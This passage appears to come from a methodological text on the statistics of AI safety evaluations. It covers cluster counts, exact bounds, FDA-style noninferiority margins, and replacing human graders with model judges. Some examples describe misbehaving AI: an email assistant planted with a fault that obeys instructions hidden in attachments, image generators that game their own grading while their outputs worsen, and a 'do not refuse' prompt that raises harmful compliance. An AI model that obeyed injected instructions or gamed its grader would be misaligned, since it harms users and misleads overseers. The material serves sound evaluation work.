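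Evaluators also have to identify the clusters correctly. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 software tasks and groups those that are variants of the same application and repair into families. A perfect result would give an upper bound of 2.8 percent if each task counted as a cluster, but 8.2 percent if each family did and there were, say, 35 families.

### Four checks for too few clusters

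Most of these checks need only the number of clusters, so an evaluator can run them before collecting any data.

| Clusters of equal size | Upper bound if nothing fails (percent) | Smallest one-sided p-value (percent) | 95 percent t quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7 | 6.3 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 45.1 | 3.1 | 2.13 |
| 12 | 22.1 | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 24 | 11.7 | 0.000006 | 1.71 |
| 50 | 5.8 | below 0.000001 | 1.68 |

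**Could a perfect result support the claim?** If the bound after a run with no failures is above the intended limit, no outcome can support the claim. This is usually the strictest check for a safety claim, and the minimum scenario counts given earlier come from it. Twenty-four scenarios are too few to pass it for a limit of 10 percent, though they easily pass the next check.

Zhu and colleagues compared models with a sign-flip test, using the difference between two models' failure rates in each scenario. If the models don't differ systematically, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. The observed combination is always counted, so with C scenarios the one-sided p-value can't be smaller than 1 in 2^C, even if one model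 does better in every scenario. A comparison can reach significance at the 5 percent level only with at least five scenarios for a one-sided test, or six for a two-sided test.

BioDisclose has enough scenarios to compare models across the whole benchmark but too few to compare them within a domain. The laboratory safety domain has four scenarios, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 12.5 percent, even though Claude failed on 11 percent of prompts there and Qwen on 84 percent. Scenarios where the models tie don't lower this minimum, because reversing the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. Claude and GPT-5.6-Sol both had no failures in pathogen biology, so at most 20 scenarios contribute to the test comparing them.

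**How much does estimating the variance reduce precision?** The t quantile with C − 1 degrees of freedom replaces the normal distribution's 1.645 to allow for error in the estimated variance. With four clusters, the quantile is 43 percent larger, so the bound is much less precise than it would be if the variance were known. With 24 clusters, the quantile is only 4 percent larger.

**Does the result depend on one cluster?** The evaluator leaves out each cluster in turn and recomputes the estimate. If the conclusion depends on a single cluster, the evidence for it is little more than one observation. The same check works for groups of scenarios. Four human gene editing scenarios produced 24 of Claude's 44 failures, and without that domain its failure rate falls from 9.2 to 5.0 percent. Claude's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol is steadier, staying between 7.8 and 18.0 points whichever domain is left out.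 BioDisclose therefore supports the ranking of these two models better than it supports Claude's exact failure rate.

A run with no failures always passes this last check. Leaving out one of 24 failure-free scenarios raises the exact bound from 11.7 to 12.2 percent but gives no information about scenarios that weren't drawn.

### Why fifty clusters is a rule of thumb

Econometricians have long studied few-cluster problems, because their data often come from a small number of regions or schools. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Cameron and Miller for the finding that cluster-robust variance estimates tend to be too low when clusters are few, and for a minimum of about 50 clusters. It also reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should reject a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent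 of the time.

The error shrinks gradually as the number of clusters grows, so a cutoff such as 50 is a judgment call. Suppose cluster averages follow a normal distribution, clusters are equal in size, and a test at the 5 percent level uses the bootstrap's variance with the normal quantile. The test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 15 percent of the time with 5 clusters, 9 percent with 12, 7 percent with 24 and 6 percent with 50.

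Real evaluations can do much worse with 50 clusters. If 2 percent of scenarios fail completely, a draw of 50 contains no failures 36 percent of the time, and the clustered standard error is then zero. If one of the 50 clusters holds half the items, the effective number of clusters is at most 3.9. An exact bound on the number of failed scenarios is valid with 10 or even 5 clusters, though it is high. A threshold of 50 concerns whether a normal approximation is tolerable, and Noonan doesn't give a number for that either.

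### A safeguard for forty clusters

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious rule. They were concerned with teams that choose the best agent workflow on a benchmark and then search the same results for task types where it loses its advantage. Their method splits the tasks in half. It uses the first half to choose the workflow and find a weak spot, expressed as extra weight on certain tasks, and the second half to test both findings.

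With 40 tasks in the second half, limits based on the normal distribution were too narrow. Xu and colleagues therefore used

lower limit = estimated difference − t × standard error

where t is the quantile of Student's t distribution at 1 − 0.05/J, with J the number of planned claims and one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. Dividing the 5 percent error rate by J is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false claim among the J within 5 percent. For ten claims and 40 tasks the quantile is 2.71, compared with 1.68 for a single claim.

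They simulated four settings with no true effect and checked how often the limits for all ten claims held at once, which should be at least 95 percent of the time:

| Method | All ten limits held (percent) |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap with normal random weights | 90.55 to 93.50 |
| The same with a variance correction | 91.95 to 93.85 |
| The same with a t adjustment | 93.75 to 95.20 |
| Bonferroni t limits | 96.40 to 97.55 |

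Only the Bonferroni limits met the target in every setting, but they rarely detected real effects. In simulations of a true ten-point loss, they detected it 3.9 percent of the time with 40 tasks whose uneven weights reduced the effective number to 20. Using 80 tasks with the same effective number raised the rate only to 4.35 percent. With 200 tasks and an effective number of 100, the rate was 40 percent, so detection depended far more on the effective number than on the raw count.

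Xu and colleagues then applied the method to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with 80 customer-service tasks, three workflows and two random seeds, for 480 runs. A workflow with planning and verification beat the baseline by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks, but the advantage on the other 40 was zero. The study confirmed none of its ten planned claims. Xu and colleagues don't take this as proof that the workflows are equivalent, because the study had little statistical power.

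The rule is strict on BioDisclose too. For ten two-sided comparisons with 24 scenarios, the quantile is 3.10, and the interval for Claude's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol runs from about −2 to 27 points. But Zhu and colleagues found this difference significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.036. They used the Holm correction, which is less conservative than Bonferroni's, so the two results can differ without either being wrong. Still, this lead is less certain than Claude's leads over the other three models.

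Xu and colleagues describe their safeguard as a tested operating rule, not a theorem. They tested it in four simulated settings on differences in success rates, which are less skewed than rare failures. Because it uses a standard error, its interval has zero width when a run has no failures. The safeguard seems useful for comparing two systems that both fail fairly often, but a developer who wants to claim that failures are rare still needs a bound on scenarios.

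### Claims about the tested scenarios only

An evaluator with too few scenarios to say anything about a population of scenarios can still make a guaranteed claim about the ones tested. Sun and colleagues do this for AI systems that analyse data and change over time. Before deploying an update, they run it on newly simulated datasets from several scenarios and compute an exact upper bound on its error rate in each scenario. They deploy the update only if every bound is below the limit. The guarantee covers only future studies that match a tested scenario.

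This works because items within a scenario are dependent only through what they share. If the claim is about one particular scenario, that scenario's failure probability is a fixed number, and runs on freshly drawn variants are independent trials with that probability. The exact bound then applies, with the number of runs as the sample size.

For a single evaluation, the 5 percent error rate doesn't have to be divided among the scenarios. The claim is that *all* of them have failure rates below the limit. If it is false, at least one scenario has a rate at or above the limit, and the evaluator makes the claim only if that scenario passes too, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. (Picking out the scenarios that passed and making a claim about those alone would need a correction.)

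Bounding the failure rate in every scenario takes many runs. To claim a failure rate below 10 percent in each of 24 scenarios, an evaluator needs at least 29 clean runs per scenario, or 696 in total. A system that fails 1 percent of the time in every scenario has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Allowing up to four failures in each scenario's 89 runs raises the system's chance of passing to 95 percent, but requires 2,136 runs.

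BioDisclose has 20 prompts per scenario, so even a scenario with no observed failures would have an upper bound of 13.9 percent on its failure rate. Its prompts are also fixed combinations of framing and wording, so the evaluator would need to draw new ones at random from a defined set of variants before claiming anything about untested wordings.

If there is no budget for that, the remaining option is to label the result descriptive. "Claude had no failures on 80 prompts from four scenarios" is true and worth reporting. A developer could add that the upper bound for similar scenarios is above 50 percent, which would stop most readers from treating the result as a safety claim. The evaluator can decide on the label before the run, because the number of scenarios and the intended limit determine whether a perfect result would be enough.

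## How drug trials set a noninferiority margin

A noninferiority test can justify replacing a full safety evaluation with a cheaper one, but the result depends on the margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. If the margin is too wide, a useless method passes. Drug regulators face the same risk with useless drugs, and their approach to setting the margin also works well for safety evaluations. The US reference is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

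### The two margins

Researchers use noninferiority trials mainly when giving patients a placebo would be unethical because an established drug prevents death or permanent injury. These trials compare the new drug with the established one to measure how much worse it is, if at all. Without an untreated group, they can't measure how much better either drug is than no treatment.

The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug can be relied on to have in the new trial. The FDA estimates it from earlier placebo-controlled trials, usually taking the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval instead of the best estimate. If the new drug is less effective than the established drug by less than M1, it is still better than placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, usually a fraction of M1.

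The heart attack drug reteplase is a simple example:

1. Pooled placebo trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. M1 was therefore 2.1 points.
2. On clinical grounds, a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit. M2 was therefore 1.05 points.
3. A new trial, INJECT, compared reteplase with streptokinase. Its one-sided 95 percent interval excluded a rise in mortality of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

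M2 can never exceed M1, even if doctors would consider a larger loss unimportant, because meeting the margin would then give no assurance that the new drug works at all. The FDA is strict about M1 but allows some flexibility on M2. It might accept a trial that rules out a loss of 52 percent of the effect when the planned limit was 50 percent.

One half is the usual choice partly because keeping more of the effect would often require impractically large trials, as the FDA acknowledges. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a trial that had to preserve 80 percent of the effect would need about six times as many patients as one that had to preserve 50 percent.

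In comments on the 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of drug industry statisticians, objected that M2 is subjective and often poorly understood, and argued that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. The FDA kept M2 because it would be wrong to rule out a placebo group on ethical grounds and then accept a drug that loses most of the existing drug's benefit. An evaluator has a similar reason to keep M2, since beating a trivial check is a very low standard for a safety evaluation.

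### Why similar results aren't enough

If two drugs give similar results, either both worked or neither did. A trial has *assay sensitivity* if it could have detected a difference of a stated size. Without a placebo group, a trial can't prove its assay sensitivity by itself. The evidence must come from earlier trials that reliably showed an effect, and the new trial must resemble them and be well run.

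The placebo trials of aspirin after a heart attack don't support a noninferiority margin. Five of the six large trials favoured aspirin, but in the largest, 10.9 percent of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7 percent on placebo. The pooled relative risk of death was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because that interval includes 1 (no effect), M1 is zero. Excluding the largest trial would have produced a margin, but the FDA doesn't allow that without a good scientific reason.

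A drug's effect in past trials must also still hold in new ones, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. Streptokinase shows how this assumption can fail. Deaths among placebo patients were falling as general care improved, so even if the drug still prevented the same proportion of deaths, it would save fewer lives per hundred patients. That made the margin of 2.1 points too large for new trials.

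Later trials of similar drugs used ratios instead. For tenecteplase, earlier evidence showed that the comparison drug, alteplase, reduced mortality to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate. A new drug that kept half of this reduction would have a mortality rate at most 0.89 times the placebo rate. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, the highest acceptable ratio of tenecteplase mortality to alteplase mortality. The trial's upper confidence limit for this ratio was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

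A trial of the blood thinner ximelagatran failed to show that it was noninferior to warfarin. Six trials of warfarin gave a pooled relative risk of 0.361 against placebo, with an upper confidence limit of 0.527. Losing all of warfarin's effect would therefore multiply the risk by at least 1/0.527, or 1.898, which is the first margin. The second margin allows half of that loss on a logarithmic scale, so it is the square root of 1.898, or 1.378. Patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper limit exceeded both margins, so the trial showed neither that ximelagatran kept half of warfarin's effect nor that it was better than a placebo.

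Careless work is especially dangerous in noninferiority trials. When patients skip their pills, the two groups look more alike. In an ordinary trial this can make an effective drug fail, but in a noninferiority trial it can let an inferior drug pass. Safety evaluations have the same weakness. If half of the runs under each method crash and the software records them as passes, a true loss of 4 points appears as 2.

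### Margins in three trials

Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, list the margins of three large trials:

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Margin (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY | Apixaban or standard treatment for blood clots | Another clot, or death | 3.5 | 95 percent |
| CAP-IT | Lower or higher dose, and shorter or longer course, of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia | Need for more antibiotics | 8 | 90 percent |
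| SECOND-LINE | Two drug combinations for HIV | Virus suppressed | 12 | 95 percent |

CAP-IT found a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, well inside its margin. The trial whose outcome included death had the smallest margin, which fits the FDA's advice to be stricter when a treatment failure is irreversible.

A wide margin can be reasonable if the treatment has a large effect. The FDA says margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common for antibiotics. In one early study of pneumonia, 41 percent of untreated patients died, compared with 17 percent of those given sulfonamides, and the lower confidence limit for the difference was 21 points. A 10-point margin would preserve about half of that effect. For streptokinase, the same margin would be nearly five times M1.

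### A margin for a cheaper safety evaluation

In a safety evaluation, the equivalent of a placebo is a check that takes almost no effort to run. M1 is what the full evaluation detects beyond that check, measured on systems with known faults. M2 is the share of those faults that decision-makers can accept missing.

In an invented example, a developer builds 60 versions of an email assistant, each with a different planted fault, such as forwarding private messages when an attachment contains instructions to do so. The trivial check, ten obviously malicious emails, catches 12 of the faults. The full evaluation, which includes those ten emails and many harder tests, catches 51. It therefore catches 39 faults that the trivial check misses, or 65 percent of the 60. The exact one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit for that proportion is 53.6 percent, so M1 is 53.6 percentage points.

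M2 should come from the consequences of missing a fault. Suppose 4 percent of candidate releases have a fault of this kind, a missed fault costs $500,000 on average, and the cheaper evaluation saves $2,000 per candidate. The saving equals the expected cost when the share of additional missed faults is

2,000/(0.04 × 500,000) = 10 percent

A loss above 10 points would cost more than it saves, so M2 can be at most 10 points, which is far below M1, as required. Money may be a poor guide if a missed fault could injure someone, but the developer can still state how many more missed faults per thousand releases it would accept. In this example, a 10-point loss means four more missed faults per thousand releases.

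The developer then plants faults in 100 new versions and runs the full evaluation. The smaller evaluation uses a subset of the same results, chosen in advance, so it can't catch anything that the full one misses. The full evaluation catches 84 faults and the smaller one catches 80. The loss is 4 in 100, and the smaller evaluation passes because the exact upper bound on the loss is 8.9 percent. If it had missed one more of the 84 faults, the bound would have been 10.2 percent and the smaller evaluation would have failed.

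This conclusion also depends on assay sensitivity. Suppose the new faults were much subtler, and the full evaluation caught only 24 of them while the trivial check caught 20 of those 24. A cheaper evaluation consisting only of the trivial check would then miss four faults that the full evaluation caught, but still pass the noninferiority test.

An evaluator can also run the trivial check, which serves as the placebo, on the new faults, because doing so harms nobody. The evaluator can then measure M1 directly in the new study instead of assuming that the earlier result still holds. The evaluator must still assume that planted faults resemble real ones. If planted faults are easier to find, both evaluations may catch nearly all of them and look equally good, even if the cheaper one would miss many real faults.

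The faults must also be independent. If the developer made the 100 versions with 25 methods, four per method, each method is a cluster. Even if the cheaper evaluation lost nothing, the bound based on 25 clusters would be 11.3 percent, which is above M2. The developer would need at least 29 methods.

### When a method that finds nothing passes

Many evaluators compare the failure rates measured by two methods on the same system instead of using planted faults. This comparison can lead to badly wrong conclusions if failures are rare.

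Suppose the full evaluation finds failures in 2 percent of items, and the evaluator allows the cheaper method to report a failure rate up to 3 percentage points lower. A program that marks every item as a pass reports a rate only 2 points lower. On 2,000 independent items, the full evaluation finds 40 failures and the program finds none. The exact upper bound on the difference is 2.6 points, which is below the 3-point margin, so the program counts as noninferior. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the bound moves closer to 2 points and further below the margin.

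Calculating M1 first would have prevented this. A trivial check that finds nothing has a rate of zero, so the full evaluation's advantage is 40 in 2,000. M1 is the lower confidence limit on that advantage, 1.5 percentage points. Any margin above that is invalid, and a margin that preserves half the effect would be 0.75 points.

The FDA gives a similar warning. If treatment lowers the failure rate from 80 to 60 percent in earlier trials, M1 is 20 points. In a later population where treatment lowers the rate from 20 to 15 percent, a drug with no effect would have a failure rate only 5 points higher than the treatment's, well within the 20-point margin.

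### Differences, ratios and shares of known failures

A margin can apply to the difference between the two reported failure rates, to their ratio, or to the share of known failures that the cheaper method catches. The table shows how four methods would do on the 2,000 items, assuming all 40 failures that the full evaluation found are real.

| Cheaper method | Loss in reported rate (points) | Ratio of reported rates | Known failures caught | False alarms |
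|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as a pass | 2.0 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 |
| Flags 40 items at random | 0 | 1.0 | about 2 percent | about 39 |
| Flags every item | −98 | 50 | 100 percent | 1,960 |
| Catches 36 failures, with 2 false alarms | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90 percent | 2 |

All four methods satisfy a 3-point margin on the difference. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 excludes the method that marks everything as a pass, but not the one that flags items at random, because its false alarms offset the failures it misses. Requiring a method to catch at least 80 percent of known failures excludes both. A method that flags every item would still meet that requirement, so a margin on detection needs a separate limit on false alarms.

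Ratios and detection shares also keep their meaning when the failure rate changes. A method that catches 80 percent of failures without false alarms understates the failure rate by 4 points when the true rate is 20 percent, but by only 0.4 points when it is 2 percent. With a 1-point margin on the difference, the method would fail in the first case and pass in the second, even though the ratio is 0.8 in both.

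The drawback is that precision depends on the number of known failures. The last method in the table missed 4 of 40, and the exact upper bound on its share of missed failures is 21.4 percent, so it narrowly fails a 20 percent limit despite the 2,000 items. The failures found by the full evaluation also exclude any that both methods miss. Planted faults help with both problems, so a margin on the share of known faults seems the best choice for a safety evaluation. A difference in reported rates is still useful if the decision depends on the rate itself, as long as the margin is well below M1.

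### How recent AI papers chose their margins

Recent AI papers have given little weight to how bad a mistake would be when setting their margins. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) comes closest to the FDA's method. Chen and Pan train image generators that partly grade their own output. Without outside grading, the generators learn to earn high grades while their images get worse. Chen and Pan ask whether outside models that grade as few as one image in 16 or 32 can do as well as a model that grades every image.

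Their margin is half the difference between grading every image and using no outside grading, with a minimum of two standard errors of the original generator's score. They ran the condition without outside grading themselves, so they had the placebo group that noninferiority trials usually lack. Unlike the FDA, they used the measured difference instead of a conservative limit. The minimum is also risky, because if outside grading had hardly helped, the minimum could have exceeded its entire effect and a useless method could have passed. The minimum never applied in their results.

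The choice of placebo mattered more:

| Generator and benchmark | No outside grading | Before training | Every image graded | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 44.9 | 49.5 | 56.0 | 5.55 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 74.5 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 2.25 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 69.4 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 3.7 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 1.9 |

Training without outside grading made both generators worse, which increased the measured effect and therefore the margin. On DPG-Bench, the margins are larger than the full gain over the untrained generators, which was 2.1 and 0.9 points, so a method could leave the generator slightly worse than before training and still count as noninferior. Chen and Pan's main result doesn't depend on the margins, because their best method, grading one image in 16, scored significantly higher in all four comparisons than grading every image.

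Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy to compare models that choose from a list of options. He preregistered the margin for one comparison and kept it for the later ones. He says he based it on the resolution of the measurement, not on a cost. With 2,000 items and accuracy near 95 percent, the confidence interval extends about 1 point each way, and he considers 2 points the smallest margin a paired comparison can show.

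Fixing the margin in advance prevents an evaluator from adjusting it to the results, but doesn't make it the right size. The same reasoning would justify a margin of about 4 points for 500 items, so collecting less data would make the standard easier to meet. A 2-point margin also allows the error rate to rise by two fifths, from 5 to 7 percent. Brom advises choosing a smaller margin when errors would do serious harm. A paired comparison can often be more precise than Brom suggests, because its precision depends on how often the two models differ. If exactly one model is right on 2 percent of the items, and those items are split evenly between the two models, the interval extends 0.6 points each way.

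Müller and colleagues tested whether a detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate for different speakers and topics. They used a margin of 2 points in either direction with 99 percent confidence, and defended the margin as stricter than those of the three drug trials. They also defended it based on the resolution of their data, noting that random halves of their smaller groups could fail the test through sampling noise alone.

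The comparison with drug trials is weak because their margins apply to different outcomes with different effects. A 2-point margin is large for a detector with an overall error rate of only 1.7 percent. The error rate was 1.3 percent for speakers from the eastern United States and 2.3 percent for those from the west, about 1.8 times as high. The interval for this difference, 0.3 to 1.7 points, excludes zero, but the groups still count as equivalent because the interval lies within the margin. A margin on the ratio of the error rates would have made this disparity visible.

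The interval also treats recordings as independent, although many share a speaker or a sentence. A design effect of just over 2 would raise the upper limit for the regional difference above 2 points. The detector clearly separated real from fake speech, but that doesn't show that the test could have revealed a bias. Müller and colleagues could have checked this by running the test on a detector with a known bias.

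In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied a way to make language models faster by using fewer of their internal subnetworks, called experts. This can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their remedy uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens. They treat a change in the share of harmful requests answered as equivalent to zero if its 90 percent interval lies within 3 percentage points of zero. Repeated runs of an unmodified model differed by up to 2.75 points, so measurement noise seems to be the main reason for a margin of this size.

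They fixed this margin after testing the first two models, which weakens the early results. They fully planned a later test on 889 new requests in advance. When the prompt told the model not to refuse, using fewer experts throughout raised the share of harmful requests answered by 21.4 percentage points on one model, 10.3 on another and 5.8 on a third. A 3-point margin therefore allows about a seventh of that increase to remain on the first model but half on the third. The remedy was noninferior on the first two models. On the third, it left a rise of 2.6 points, and the test could not rule out a rise of 3 points.

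Three points is a modest change for the models in that test, which already answered many harmful requests under the special prompt. It would be far too much for plain requests. The unmodified Qwen3-30B answered 1.3 percent of harmful requests without the special prompt, so a rise of just under 3 points would more than triple its rate.

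## Replacing human graders with a cheaper model

In many safety evaluations, people read the transcripts and decide whether each case passed. A language model can do this faster and more cheaply. If a test shows that the model grades about as well as people do, an evaluator can have it do all the grading. Or the model can grade only the cases it is confident about, and people can grade the rest.

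### Comparing the model with each person in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for handing over all the grading. Several people, ideally three or more, first grade the same items. For pass-or-fail grades the test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
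2. Whoever has the larger share does better on that item. Equal shares are a tie.
3. Take the share of items on which the person did better and subtract the share on which the model did better. The result is the model's loss against that person.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the loss is below an allowance, ε. If it is, the model wins against that person.
5. Repeat this for everyone, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

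Suppose that on 100 items the person does better on 15, the model does better on 6, and they tie on 79. The person's net advantage is 9 percentage points, with a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of 16.5. The model wins if ε is 0.2 but loses if it is 0.15 or 0.1.

The allowance, ε, exists because the model is cheaper than human graders. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for replacing experts, 0.15 for skilled graders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most and, as the most reliable graders, are the hardest to match. If the human graders often disagree, ε should be smaller, because matching an unreliable grader proves little.

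The t-test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100. In their experiments, the best model for a dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and typically needed 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1.

The study tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, eight of the datasets had at least one model that passed. The exceptions were MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations, and SummEval, which rates summaries of news articles. Adding four graded examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator should therefore test each kind of judgment separately.

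### Epsilon as a noninferiority margin

The allowance ε is a noninferiority margin, measured as the share of items on which the person does better minus the share on which the model does better. This measure counts a missed failure and a false alarm equally, though in a safety evaluation a missed failure is usually much worse.

It also causes problems when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 items fail, three people each grade every item correctly, and the model is a program that marks every item as a pass. The program ties with the people on 95 items and loses on 5, so its loss is 5 points. The program passes the test at all three recommended values of ε.

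Calderon and colleagues noticed this problem in SummEval, where experts gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would pass. They weight the items so that each grade counts equally. With these weights, the program's loss rises to 50 points and the program fails. But with only 5 failures, the weighted test has an effective sample size of 19, below their minimum of 30. An ε of 0.2 is still generous, because a model with no false alarms could miss up to 40 percent of the failures before its weighted loss reached 20 points.

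The program that passes everything corresponds to the placebo. In the unweighted example, human graders score only 5 points higher than it does, so M1 is at most 5 points and an ε of 0.2 is at least four times too large.

Calderon and colleagues found the useful range of ε from their results. Almost every model failed on every dataset below 0.05 and almost every model passed above 0.3, and their recommended values lie in between. The test therefore separates the models of 2024 well, but the range isn't based on how much grading error is tolerable. They say that a researcher should consider the consequences of mistakes, but their rule of thumb depends only on who the graders are.

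Savings alone can't justify a margin, because the acceptable loss also depends on how much a wrong grade costs. If an expert charges $10 per item and the model costs almost nothing, switching saves about $1,000 per hundred items. A loss of 20 points means about 20 more wrong grades per hundred, which would cancel the savings if each wrong grade cost $50. If each cost $10,000, perhaps because an unsafe system gets released, a loss of 0.1 points would cancel them. The larger margin for experts is partly defensible, because a better grader has a larger advantage over a trivial one and so a larger M1. But evaluators tend to hire experts when mistakes are serious, which calls for a smaller M2.

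The test also measures agreement with the human graders, which isn't always the same as accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test reproduces the graders' majority vote. If most of the graders overlook a kind of failure, the best-scoring model will overlook it too.

### When the graded items share scenarios

The t-test treats items as independent, but many of the datasets have clusters. SummEval's 6,400 scores come from 100 articles, each with 16 summaries that people rated on four qualities. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 7.3. Clustering would matter little in a random sample of 100 scores, which would mostly come from different articles, but a safety evaluator with ten scenarios can't avoid clustering by sampling this way.

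Suppose the 100 items in the first example came from ten scenarios of ten items each, and the differences between person and model had a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios. The standard error would nearly double. With nine degrees of freedom, the upper limit on the loss would rise from 16.5 to about 25 points, and the model would fail even with an ε of 0.2.

The evaluator can correct for shared scenarios by averaging the differences within each scenario and running the t-test on the averages. The minimum of 30 items then becomes a minimum of 30 scenarios, which many safety evaluations don't have. Adding graders wouldn't help, because they would be grading the same scenarios.

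### Letting the model decide the clear cases

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, use human graders only for the difficult cases. They study AI agents that attempt tasks such as booking a flight or repairing code. A judge model reads the record of each attempt and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the agent succeeded. The evaluator automatically rejects attempts that score below one threshold, accepts those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to human graders.

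Gan and colleagues want thresholds that automate as many decisions as possible while keeping the error rate among those decisions within a limit, usually 10 percent. For rejections, an error is a successful attempt that the judge rejected. Several agents attempt each task, so the tasks correspond to scenarios and the attempts to items.

Their procedure, TaskBoot, uses a calibration set of tasks for which the true outcomes are available. For rejections it has five steps:

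1. Before looking at the outcomes, list 40 candidate thresholds, spread evenly from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count the rejected attempts and the wrong rejections in every task.
3. Draw as many tasks as there are in the set, with replacement, and compute the error rate among their rejected attempts. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the 99.875th percentile of these error rates. This applies the Bonferroni correction for 40 thresholds, which divides the 5 percent error rate by 40.
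5. Certify the threshold if that percentile is within the budget, and use the certified threshold that rejects the most attempts.

For example, suppose a threshold rejects three attempts in each of 40 tasks, and 3 of the 120 rejections are wrong. If the errors are in three different tasks, the 99.875th percentile is 7.5 percent and TaskBoot certifies the threshold. If all three are in one task, enough resamples include that task five times to raise the percentile to 12.5 percent, and TaskBoot doesn't certify the threshold.

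### Results on simulated and real tasks

Gan and colleagues simulated evaluations with 20 to 500 tasks, about eight attempts per task, and correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They ran 300 trials in each setting and measured the chosen threshold's true error rate on 150,000 new attempts. TaskBoot exceeded its 10 percent budget in at most 1 percent of trials.

They also applied several procedures to seven collections of real attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that each procedure could reject automatically with a 10 percent budget. The judge was a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned for all but the two code collections. The last column covers two methods with a finite-sample guarantee: an exact bound on one attempt per task and a Hoeffding bound on task averages.

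| Collection | Tasks | Attempts | Correlation | Exact bound, attempts treated as independent | TaskBoot | Guaranteed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 84 | 1,280 | 0.25 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Terminal | 13 | 520 | 0.43 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Live websites | 68 | 200 | 0.49 | 46.5 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 32 | 512 | 0.80 | 85.9 | 78.9 | 0 |
| Simple web tasks, strong agents | 32 | 256 | 0.81 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 0 |
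| Code repair | 382 | 899 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilingual code repair | 7 | 21 | 0.00 | 0 | 61.9 | 0 |

On the larger code collection, no method certified anything because hidden tests determine the outcome and the judge has no access to them. For other tasks, Gan and colleagues estimate that if human review takes six minutes per attempt, their best procedure for training the judge saves 59 hours per thousand attempts on live websites and 30 hours on tool use.

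As a further check, thresholds were chosen on one set of tasks and errors were measured on another. With an error budget of 10 percent, the error rates were between 0.8 and 3.7 percent. With a budget of 20 percent, the highest was 11.6 percent. These rates are reassuring, but they are only estimates from samples.

The evidence against treating attempts as independent is weaker than it first appears. On simple web tasks with weak agents and a 20 percent budget, the independent bound certified a threshold that rejected 98 percent of attempts. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5 percent of resamples. Resampling shows how much the error rate varies between sets of similar tasks, but not how often the true rate exceeds the budget. In their simulations, where they knew the true rate, the independent bound almost never failed, even in three settings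 designed to make it fail. They attribute this to slack from the Bonferroni correction.

The 98 percent figure is also weak evidence of the judge's quality. Agents succeeded on only 16 percent of these attempts, so a program that rejected every attempt would have an error rate of 16 percent, which is within the budget.

### Why the guaranteed methods certified nothing

In the simulations with a correlation of 0.5 and 100 tasks, TaskBoot automated 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 6 percent for one attempt per task and none for Hoeffding's bound. With 500 tasks, these averages were 64, 62 and 56 percent, respectively. Gan and colleagues conclude that methods with a guarantee are useless at realistic numbers of tasks.

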